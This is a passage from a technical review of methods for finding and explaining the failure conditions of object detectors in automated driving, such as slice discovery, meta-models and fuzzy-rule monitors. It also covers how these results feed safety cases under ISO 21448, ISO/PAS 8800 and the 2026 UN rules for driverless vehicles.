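where e_S and n_S are the error rate and size of the slice, and e_D and n_D are those of the whole dataset. For the 200 pedestrians at dusk, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.40. A slice of 100 objects with the same error rate would get −2.10, so the search strongly prefers large slices.

CLIP's tagging mistakes usually make a weak slice look better than it is. For example, a detector might miss 20 per cent of people in dark clothing and 4 per cent of people in light clothing. If only 70 per cent of the people tagged "dark" wear dark clothing, the tagged group has a miss rate of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 15.2 per cent. If 90 per cent of the untagged people wear light clothing, their miss rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 per cent.

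The researchers use Bayes' theorem to reverse this mixing. With e₁ and e₀ for the error rates with and without the tag, and p and q for the shares of correct tags in the two groups, the true rate is

[ q · e₁ − (1 − p) · e₀ ] / (p + q − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.9 × 15.2 − 0.3 × 5.6)/0.6 = 20 per cent, the correct value. Human checkers estimate p and q by examining 60 images for each tag. If p + q is close to 1, the tags carry almost no information and the method discards the slice. The formula assumes that, for people of the same kind, the detector errs equally often whether the tag is right or wrong. The researchers found that this is not always true. Deep shadow, for example, could confuse both CLIP and the detector.

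The correction mostly helped on the celebrity photographs. The classifier failed on 69 per cent of women in hats, while the uncorrected estimate was 38 per cent and the corrected estimate was 61 per cent. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69 per cent compared with a true rate of 51 per cent. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate.

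They then looked for missed pedestrians in three public datasets, leaving out very small figures. The table shows the weakest of the five top-ranked slices for each network:

| Network and images | Weakest slice | Corrected error rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, US streets (BDD100K) | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| SETR, German streets (Cityscapes) | Adults with dark skin | 10.5% | 1.5% |
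| Panoptic-FCN, railways (RailSem19) | Young people with dark skin | 100% | 64.4% |

The first and last rows should be read with caution. All five top slices for BDD100K include the tag "not blurry", which was right for only 48 per cent of the checked images. The tag "blurry" was right for 71 per cent, so p + q − 1 is 0.19, and the formula multiplies the observed rate by 3.7 before the subtraction. A small error in the checks could therefore make a slice look much weaker than it is. In the last row, the published gap to the average implies a corrected rate of about 110 per cent, apparently capped at 100. The researchers did not retrain any of the networks, so it is unknown whether training on more images of these groups would help.

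### When the tag is not the cause

A slice can have a high error rate for reasons other than the attribute that defines it. If most people in dark clothing appear far from the camera, the distance may be the problem. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) check for this by matching each pedestrian in the smaller of two slices with the most similar one in the other, based on distance, visibility, size and position in the image. They then compare only the matched pairs.

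They applied this to 24,424 pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, which builds them from a set of 3D figures. A segmentation network performed worst on figures 9 and 23, where its average IoU was 18 and 20 percentage points lower, respectively, than on figure 26, the best. After matching, its average IoU was 3 points higher on figure 9 than on figure 26, but still 24 points lower on figure 23.

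Figure 9 had evidently appeared in harder situations, so more images of it would probably waste money. Figure 23 may be a real weakness, but the researchers did not retrain the network to find out. Matching can only rule out recorded causes. The test also excluded pedestrians with an IoU of zero, so it compares how well the network outlined people, not how often it missed them completely.

### Why a long search finds false weaknesses

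The more slices a program tests, the more of them look weak by chance. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran HiBug2, a tag-based method that combined up to three tags and produced 3,666 slices. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of objects under all conditions, so there is no weakness to find, and each slice contains 20 objects. As calculated above, 1.6 per cent of such slices have at least four misses. The search would return about 58 slices with a miss rate of 20 per cent or more, each with a plausible name.

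The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false finding by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, a slice counts as a weakness only if luck would produce its result less than 0.0014 per cent of the time. The slice with 40 misses in 200 objects easily meets this threshold. A slice of 20 objects would need eight misses, so the correction also excludes many real weaknesses in small groups.

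The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m slices by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no weakness), finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and keeps the first k slices. Under suitable conditions, at most 5 per cent of the findings are false on average. Developers can also retest the candidates on new images. In the example, only about one of the 58 false weaknesses would again show four misses in 20 new objects.

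Gannamaneni and colleagues' search has no such test. It requires each slice to hold at least 1 per cent of the data and, in most of their experiments, to have at least 1.5 times the average error rate. These limits remove the smallest slices, but it is still unclear how many of the rest are due to chance. The slices also overlap. All of the top seven for the celebrity photographs included hats, so they largely described the same weakness.

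### Testing hypotheses about failing objects

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Apple, object that tags cannot express relations between objects. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not distinguish a bicycle behind a person from one behind a car. Their method, GH-ESD, uses whole phrases instead:

1. A language model lists situations in which a detector might fail. It also derives phrases from descriptions of regions in a sample of the images.
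2. A vision-language model receives an image, the box around an object and a phrase, and answers whether the phrase fits.
3. A program applies the softmax function to the model's raw numbers for "yes" and "no", and the resulting probability of "yes" is the score c.
4. It takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by score and fits a straight line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows. If the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, it keeps the phrase as a weakness.

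If the error rate rises from 30 per cent at c = 0.6 to 50 per cent at c = 0.9, the slope is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 and the phrase passes. The test kept the phrase about dumpsters that look like trucks and rejected the one about very distant cars, for which the errors showed no steady trend. Choosing the steepest of many windows can produce patterns from noise, especially as a window may hold as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which did about as well and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

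They also built a benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 everyday, driving and face images. The errors came from four detectors and a segmentation network. Three researchers defined 21 weaknesses each for detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to them. The weaknesses include missed people inside cars, trailers reported as trucks and red traffic signs reported as stop signs, but many concern faces, books or umbrellas.

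| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the ten best-matching objects | 73% | 63% |
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Proposed slices related to a defined weakness | 74% | 36% |
| Defined weaknesses found | 90% | 71% |

A language model judged the last two rows. The benchmark is also cleaner than real test data because the researchers replaced all errors outside the defined weaknesses with correct outputs.

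To test whether a finding helps improve the detector, Zhang and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN with more weight on images that showed a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent after ordinary retraining on the same kind of images. However, the weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference. These figures are for all bicycles, not just the partly hidden ones.

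### Rules from simulated scenes

In a simulator, the tags are already known. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) describes scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which each property can have a range of values. One program places a car on a traffic island 5 to 20 metres ahead, turned by up to 90 degrees, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. Scenic draws random values from these ranges, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V renders the images.

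The researchers ran SqueezeDet, a detector they had trained on 10,000 images from the game, on 950 images of each of four scenarios. They counted an image as a failure if its F1 score was 0.8 or lower, so one ghost beside a correctly detected car was enough. Two algorithms then looked for rules that predict failure. A decision tree splits all the scenes by one condition after another, while the anchors method starts from a single scene and looks for a short rule that nearly always holds for similar ones. Finally, the researchers added the best rule to the Scenic program and generated 500 new images:

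| Scenario | Rule for failure | Failures before | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | Within 8.84 m, one car model, one side of the island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another | After 7:30, nearer car within 11.3 m, any weather but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge in front of a low sun | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's direction and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
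| Car suddenly changes lane | Three particular car models in certain colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Testing on 500 new images guards against false findings from a long search, because a rule that fit the first images only by luck would not raise the failure rate in the new ones. The first rule is surprising because the detector did worse when the car was close. The last rule is too specific to suggest a cause, even if it is reliable within the game.

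Kim and colleagues suggest retraining on the generated images but report no retraining results. Their failure rates do not apply to real roads because they kept the camera in one place for each scenario and sampled all properties uniformly from their ranges. When a program did not specify the weather, a blizzard was as common as clear weather. The game also added pedestrians that were not in any program, and the detector often misidentified them as cars.

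### Missing data and unnamed dimensions

All of these methods can find only the weaknesses that the test images expose. If no image shows a person on an electric scooter, no cluster or slice can reveal that the detector misses such people. Having only a few such images hardly helps. Gannamaneni and colleagues had about 2,240 pedestrians from BDD100K and required each slice to contain at least 1 per cent of them, which excludes any slice with fewer than 23 people. A simulator can produce missing scenes, but only by varying properties that someone has programmed into it.

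The search can also miss a weakness that is present in the data if no dimension describes it. Suppose 2 per cent of pedestrians are backlit, like the woman in the low sun, and the detector misses 40 per cent of them and 4.3 per cent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 5 per cent. If the experts did not think of backlight, CLIP may tag these dark silhouettes as "dark clothing", along with another 38 per cent of pedestrians. That slice has a miss rate of 6.1 per cent, so a search with a cut-off of 1.5 times the average, or 7.5 per cent, would not report it. Even if it did, the developers would collect images of people in dark clothing instead of backlit people.

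Clustering in feature space might group the backlit pedestrians without a list of dimensions, but an engineer would still have to notice that they are all backlit. GH-ESD can propose phrases that no expert wrote down, although Zhang and colleagues warn that its list may be incomplete. In their segmentation test, none of its phrases matched the weakness "surfboard on land".

Ghost detections are even harder to cover with a fixed list of dimensions. Gannamaneni and colleagues search only for misses because a list for ghosts would have to describe almost everything else on the street that a detector could mistake for a person.

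## Measuring how operating conditions change the error rate

A search for weak slices finds the conditions in which a detector does worst. Developers can also choose the conditions first, such as distance, occlusion and rain, and estimate how the chance of a miss changes with each. They base these estimates on every labelled road user in a test set, detected or missed.

### From a list of factors to a meta-model

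The procedure usually goes as follows:

1. The developers list the factors that might matter. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) sorts the sources of such factors into the vehicle itself, the environment and the target, so that glare, for instance, can involve the camera, the sun and the car ahead.
2. They attach a value of each factor to every labelled object. Some values come with the dataset, and the developers calculate others, such as the distance to the object.
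3. They run the detector and record a hit or a miss for each object.
4. They train a meta-model, a simple second model that predicts hit or miss from the factors alone. It never receives the image.
5. They read off how much each factor influences the prediction, usually with Shapley values.

The meta-model is often a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

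Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of pedestrians in four groups, and the detector finds these shares of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Fully visible | Half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 75% |
| Far | 70% | 20% |

The meta-model's average prediction is 65 per cent. For a pedestrian who is far away and half hidden, it predicts 20 per cent, which is 45 points lower. Distance alone would lower the prediction to 45 per cent, and occlusion alone to 47.5. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding the factors, distance accounts for 23.75 of the 45 points and occlusion for 21.25. The average size of a factor's contribution over many pedestrians gives its global influence.

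The developers can also estimate the miss rate in another city by weighting the four rates by the exposures there, as long as each group's rate is the same in both cities.

### Three camera detectors

In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) applied the procedure to the camera detectors SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. They used 36,000 test images from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, with about 126,000 labelled road users and animals.

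The first analysis grouped the objects by each of 22 factors and compared recall between the groups. The size of the object's bounding box made the largest difference. Recall rose from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90 per cent for large ones, then fell again for objects that filled the image. Recall was about 20 percentage points lower for objects seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. The detectors also had higher recall for adults than for children.

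Many of the factors overlap, which makes their influences hard to separate. Ponn and colleagues therefore tested how well the other 21 factors predicted each one. They dropped the most predictable factors, unless this made the meta-model much less accurate, and kept fifteen. For example, they dropped the "night" label because the time of day already contained the same information.

The random forests predicted hit or miss correctly for 81.4 to 84.8 per cent of objects, depending on the detector. The counts for RetinaNet were:

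| | Forest predicts a miss | Forest predicts a detection |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet missed the object | 8,065 | 3,046 |
| RetinaNet detected it | 3,195 | 21,658 |

The forest was right 83 per cent of the time, a moderate improvement on the 69 per cent that always predicting a detection would have achieved. It failed to predict 27 per cent of the misses. These may depend on things outside the list, such as clothing or the background.

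For one pedestrian, the forest's output was 0.600, slightly below its baseline of 0.629. She was close and not cut off by the image edge, which raised the value, but her small bounding box and the class "pedestrian" lowered it. RetinaNet did detect her. Across 1,000 random objects, occlusion and class had the most influence and rain had the least.

These values explain the forest's predictions, and they explain the detector's behavior only as far as the forest reproduces it. They also depend on the images in the dataset. Ponn and colleagues point out that nuScenes has no images with very strong glare, which explains why glare had little influence in their results. Their forest would therefore be a poor guide to why a detector missed the woman in the low sun.

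### Hard to detect or rare in training

A detector may do badly in a condition because the condition is difficult or because the training data contained few examples of it. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two causes. They examined 21 factors, four of them new, with six networks on a large synthetic dataset and five on real street images from CityPersons.

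One new factor, "contrast to background", applies to the woman in the low sun. It is the difference between a pedestrian's contrast and that of her surroundings, where the contrast of an image region is c = σ/128 and σ is the standard deviation of its grey values. Another factor, boundary edge strength, measures how clearly a person's outline stands out. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark wall.

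Bayzidi and colleagues call a factor performance-limiting only if recall changes with it and the change does not simply follow how common each value is in the data. Nine factors met both conditions: occlusion, distance, box height, crowding, fog, road wetness and three measures of edge strength. Occlusion had the strongest effect. Brightness and contrast to background did not meet both conditions.

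The researchers selected factors partly by looking at graphs. They kept boundary edge strength despite its low correlation coefficient because they saw a clear relation in its curve. They advise against dismissing the rejected factors before training on more balanced data.

More training images should help with rare conditions but may not help with difficult ones, so distinguishing the two helps developers choose a remedy. The distinction does not affect the error rate, because missing a backlit person is an error whether or not the cause is a lack of training images.

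### Six detectors and three measures

Ponn and colleagues studied only cameras and only misses. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, who credit them with the first analysis of this kind, added lidar and ghost detections. They tested six detectors on pedestrians in the nuScenes validation set:

| Detector | Sensor | Recall | Precision |
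|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| MonoDIS | Camera | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| SpatialDETR | Camera | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Megvii | Lidar | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 0.85 | 0.82 |

A detection counted as correct if its class was right and its centre was within 2 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The factors included the pedestrian's distance, speed, posture, occlusion and apparent size, as well as the district, the time and readings from the nearest weather station.

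The researchers measured the influence of operating conditions in three ways. One is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares pedestrians in pairs and ranges from −1 to 1. If the farther person in a pair is usually the one the detector missed, the tau between distance and detection is negative. Tau captures only trends that consistently rise or consistently fall.

Mutual information also captures other patterns. For a factor X and the outcome Y it is

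I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which is zero if the two are independent. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of people seen from the front, 50 per cent of those seen from the side and 90 per cent of those seen from behind, and all three views are equally common. Ordered by angle, the losses and gains cancel and tau is zero, but the mutual information is 0.14 bits. In the study, the pedestrian's heading had a similar pattern, with a relatively high mutual information that tau did not reflect.

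The third measure, a random forest with Shapley values, analyzes the factors together rather than one at a time like the first two. The researchers filled in missing factors with values that fit the known ones, to avoid impossible combinations such as a distant pedestrian who fills the image.

For the camera detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion ranked highest on all three measures. The lidar detectors depended less on distance and more on posture and speed, and they missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Camera detectors may share some of this weakness. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found higher miss rates for pedestrians with their legs together, a common stance when waiting at a crossing, than for those with open legs or bent knees.

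The cameras also produced more ghosts at long range. The matching rule may explain part of this, because cameras have to estimate depth. If a detector recognises a distant pedestrian but places her 3 metres too far away, the error counts as both a miss and a ghost.

Ghosts are harder to analyse because there is no real object to describe. The researchers had only the size, distance and direction of the reported box, along with the scene data. In the forests for lidar ghosts, the length of the box mattered most.

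### When the measures disagree

The three measures gave conflicting results for PointPillars. According to tau and mutual information, its misses depended strongly on posture and speed. In the random forest, the length of the pedestrian's box had the most influence, followed by factors such as distance and district. Posture, speed and occlusion had little influence in the forest, while even wind direction and dew point had a moderate influence.

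Related factors can substitute for each other in a forest. A person in mid-stride has a longer box than one standing still, so length may have stood in for posture. The weather data do not change within a 20-second scene, so dew point may have identified particular scenes.

Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that several meta-models can predict equally well while relying on different factors, and that the factors influencing a prediction may not cause the errors. A developer who read only the random forest's ranking of factors might collect images of pedestrians of different lengths when the real problem was pedestrians standing still.

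### Why rain comes last

Both nuScenes studies found that rain hardly mattered, but this may be due to the dataset. Kuznietsov and colleagues had about 6,000 annotated moments from only 150 scenes. Rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour, whereas heavy rain means more than 6. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, although fog typically means less than half a kilometre. The lowest temperature was 21.7 °C, so there was no snow or frost. The readings also came from weather stations that could be some distance from the car.

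*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) counts 24 daytime scenes with rain in the same validation set. The rain label does not record intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. The rainy and clear scenes also differ in location and traffic, so a difference in recall between them could be due to location or traffic rather than rain.

With so few scenes, the estimated miss rate is imprecise even if each scene contains hundreds of pedestrians. Suppose the miss rate varies between rainy scenes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average over 24 independent scenes then has a margin of error of about 6 points at 95 per cent confidence.

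Global influence also understates the harm of rare conditions because it averages over all objects. If a yes-or-no factor applies to a share q of objects and lowers the chance of detection by d, independently of the other factors, its average absolute Shapley value is 2dq(1 − q). Fog that lowers the chance by 60 percentage points but affects one pedestrian in 1,000 has a value of 0.0012. Occlusion that lowers it by 10 percentage points but affects half of all pedestrians has a value of 0.05, about 40 times as much. The ranking combines how harmful a factor is with how common it is in the dataset, and a developer needs to know these separately.

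Results differ when tests cover a wider range of conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports experiments with controlled weather, in which fog density and the height of the sun were the most influential weather parameters. Occlusion was also important. In one clear-weather run, the perception system failed to recognise a partly hidden stop sign for a substantial part of the approach.

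*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime images. Their performance on pedestrians typically dropped by less than 15 per cent in fog and snow, but often by more than 35 per cent at night. These drops reflect both the difficulty of the conditions and their absence from the training data, the two effects that Bayzidi and colleagues tried to separate.

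### Snow that seems to help

Results are still hard to interpret when the data cover more varied weather. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) applied Kuznietsov and colleagues' three measures to two winter datasets from Michigan and Canada. They sorted lidar scans by how much snow was in the air and tested how well five detectors found cars. Average precision rose as the snow got heavier.

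When the researchers filtered the snowflakes out of the Michigan scans, the upward trend remained and average precision rose by a further 6.72 per cent on average, so falling snow did not cause the improvement. Cars in the snowier scans returned more lidar points, with correlations of 0.82 in Michigan and 0.73 in Canada. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters more light back to the sensor than smooth paint does.

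In their random forests, snowfall had almost no influence, while the number of points on the car had a lot. They treat the number of points as a confounder, a third factor that distorts the comparison. But if lying snow adds the points, they are part of how snowy weather affects detection. A forest that has the number of points as an input attributes their effect to that number instead of to snow.

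A developer could misuse the rates by applying them to the start of a snowfall or to pedestrians. When snow starts falling, the air is full of flakes and the cars are still clean, so detection may be worse than the rate for heavy snow suggests. The rates don't cover pedestrians, whom Yang and Bos leave to future work.

### Different factors at different distances

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide differences within it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which of two detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, found each of 187,544 objects in nuScenes. Their results give these miss rates:

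| Distance | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% |

Over all distances, the camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 per cent. Both missed the same 31.2 per cent of objects, more than the 21 per cent expected if their misses were independent, partly because distance makes detection harder for either sensor. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a second sensor.

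The researchers then calculated Shapley values separately for each distance band. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 metres, the class of object from 10 to 30 metres, its volume from 30 to 50 metres and distance beyond 50 metres. Over the whole dataset, the number of points ranked first, distance second and class third, which did not match the order in any single band.

The meta-model that Cao and colleagues trained on nuScenes kept about 90 per cent of its score when they applied it to KITTI and Waymo without retraining. This suggests that geometric factors carry over between cities and sensors better than expected. The researchers left out weather and light because a label for the whole scene cannot explain why the camera detected one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next. Such labels can still show how much rain changes the average error rate, which is needed for an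 estimate covering the whole ODD.

### Fuzzy rules with error bounds

A random forest contains too many branches for a person to read. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used a small set of fuzzy rules instead. Their algorithm groups images with similar conditions into "dataclouds", each around a typical example p. An image with conditions o belongs to a cloud to the degree

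μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where σ measures the spread of the cloud. The degree is 1 at the typical example and 0.5 at a distance of σ. Each cloud has a rule that predicts from the conditions whether the detector will make an error. If a new image fits no existing cloud, the algorithm starts another, so training can continue as recordings arrive.

The researchers trained the rules on 6,127 images from BDD100K and the errors of the YOLOv5x6 detector. The conditions were weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. The algorithm found ten clouds and classified eight as reliable. The other two represented dark city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days.

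Salvi and colleagues used these clouds to write a human-readable ODD description that excludes the two unreliable ones. The description gives only one value each for brightness, contrast and clearness, so a reader cannot tell where an exclusion begins or ends. It is also strange that a cloud whose typical scene is a snowy street in daytime counts as reliable, while one whose typical scene is an overcast street does not.

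Each cloud has an error rate γ, to which the researchers add a margin for the limited sample of n images:

Δ = z √( γ(1 − γ)/n )

For 99 per cent confidence, z is about 2.58. A cloud of 600 images with a 20 per cent error rate would have a margin of 4.2 percentage points, and the developers would work with a rate of 24.2 per cent. The formula assumes that the images are independent.

Salvi and colleagues weighted each cloud's rate by its share of the images and got 23.2 per cent for the eight reliable clouds. They then assumed a stopped car ahead every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images a second, and calculated a dangerous miss in 0.051 per cent of images, or about 18 misses an hour.

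That figure is far too high to support a safety claim, but it is also very cautious because it counts every missed image as a crash. In the researchers' scenario, a crash takes 14 misses in a row. The calculation combines error rates with exposure, which the nuScenes studies don't do. But it uses each cloud's share of the dataset as the exposure, and the BDD100K images were not chosen to match the mix of conditions on a particular vehicle's roads.

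The rules can also run as a monitor in the car. Salvi and colleagues compared them with four alternatives on new images within their ODD. All values are shares of images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
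| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy rules raised the fewest false alarms but caught only about 4 per cent of the errors and none of the dangerous misses. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the rules increase safety more than other monitors do. The researchers argue that there was little room for improvement because the ODD already excluded unreliable conditions, but about 41 per cent of the images within the ODD still contained an error.

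The comparison is doubtful. The first two columns should add up to the share of images with an error, which is the same for every monitor, but the sums range from 39.6 to 47.5 per cent.

### Which parts of an ODD the data cover

The evidence differs greatly from one part of an ODD to another:

| Conditions | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Distance, occlusion and object size in cities | Large samples, similar results for several detectors and datasets |
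| Posture and movement of pedestrians | Large samples, but only associations |
| Night | Large drops for detectors trained on daytime images |
| Light rain | Few nuScenes scenes, which also differ in place and traffic |
| Snow | Lidar rates for cars, with little on pedestrians |
| Heavy rain, thick fog, strong glare | No suitable nuScenes scenes; some deliberate tests of fog and sun angle |
| Country roads and motorways | Not in nuScenes, which comes from city centres |

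A meta-model gives no warning when a developer applies it outside this range. A decision tree splits rainfall only at values between those in its training data, so a forest of such trees trained on rain of up to 3.4 millimetres an hour makes the same prediction for 20 millimetres as for 3.4, all else being equal. The developer would get a precise-looking miss rate for a cloudburst, but it would be the rate for light rain.

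For a city ODD limited to dry days, developers can use data like these to estimate how misses vary with distance and occlusion, provided they use their own detector and measure exposure on their own streets. Ponn and colleagues showed that the detector matters when they raised Faster R-CNN's recall from 46 to 67 per cent on the same kind of images by fine-tuning it on nuScenes. If the ODD includes fog or heavy rain, developers have to record pedestrians in those conditions first, or exclude the conditions until they have.

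## What safety standards ask of explanations

To show that a car is safe enough to sell, manufacturers need more than the rate at which a detector misses people in rain or at a distance. They make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims until tests or analysis can support each one.

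### From a crash target to a miss rate

Safety claims about a whole vehicle usually concern crashes, while developers test detectors by counting the objects they miss. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite an earlier safety case template that contains both kinds of claim. One is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

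Salay and colleagues connect the two levels with probabilities. For each dangerous situation i, such as approaching a stopped car, the developers work out which sequences of misperceptions could cause a crash. The risk of a crash due to perception is then at most

Σᵢ eᵢ · mᵢ · cᵢ + r,

where eᵢ is the exposure to the situation, mᵢ the chance that such a sequence occurs in it, cᵢ the chance that the sequence ends in a crash, and r an allowance for situations missing from the list. The developers then divide mᵢ among conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding:

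mᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · mᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the share of these situations in which condition j holds, and mᵢⱼ is the chance of a dangerous sequence under that condition. The formula extends the earlier sum of exposure times miss rate to crashes. Developers can start from a crash target and divide it into limits for each condition, or start from measured miss rates and calculate a limit on crashes. After retraining the network, they must remeasure the miss rates, but the structure of the argument stays the same.

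The researchers analyzed one situation, in which a car using the lidar detector PointPillars approaches a stopped car on a clear summer day in a small German city. The approaching car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Its tracker, which follows objects over time, loses an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and braking must then stop for another five frames before a crash becomes possible. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

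| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.00112% | 0.00886% |

The total is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres and count every such sequence as a crash, which gives an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. This limit is far too weak to support a claim of safety, although the true crash rate may be much lower.

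They conclude that crowded scenes contribute most of the risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in those scenes. The limit for crowded scenes is high because the test included only 67 such frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same detector and miss rate, the total would fall to about a ninth of its current value.

The calculation also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, crashes could be ten times as frequent as the calculated limit, while the average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

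Knowing why a detector missed a car could help developers decide whether to assume that its errors vary from frame to frame or persist. In one of the researchers' examples, errors caused by rain or snow vary, while errors caused by a car's reflective surface persist. Developers still need to measure the miss rates.

### Triggers, chains, data and monitoring

ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions and to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Abrecht and colleagues explain that developers must also monitor vehicles in the field to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks.

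ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, applies the trigger-to-hazard chain to AI components. According to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), it mainly requires developers to analyse which faults and insufficiencies lead to AI errors, show that their datasets are complete and representative, and keep monitoring the system after release. The specification lists causal Bayesian networks (graphs of causes and effects with probabilities attached) and counterfactual analysis among the possible techniques.

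The University of York's AMLAS guidance, published in 2021, describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A manufacturer cannot be certified against AMLAS, because it is guidance rather than a standard.

Two of these documents mention explanations directly. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property in an annex. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in their tests. A detector that recognised pedestrians by the kerb beside them, for instance, could then fail despite a low miss rate.

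ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024 were still in use in April 2026, when a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles included them in its reference list. The list appears on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Manufacturers now face a legal demand for safety cases as well. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each country's own rules.

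Manufacturers must show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must support this with simulation, track tests and road trials, and must monitor and report on vehicles in service. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026).

The law firm Sidley says the draft relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts depend more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify its own limit on missed pedestrians. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick calls the regulation technology neutral.

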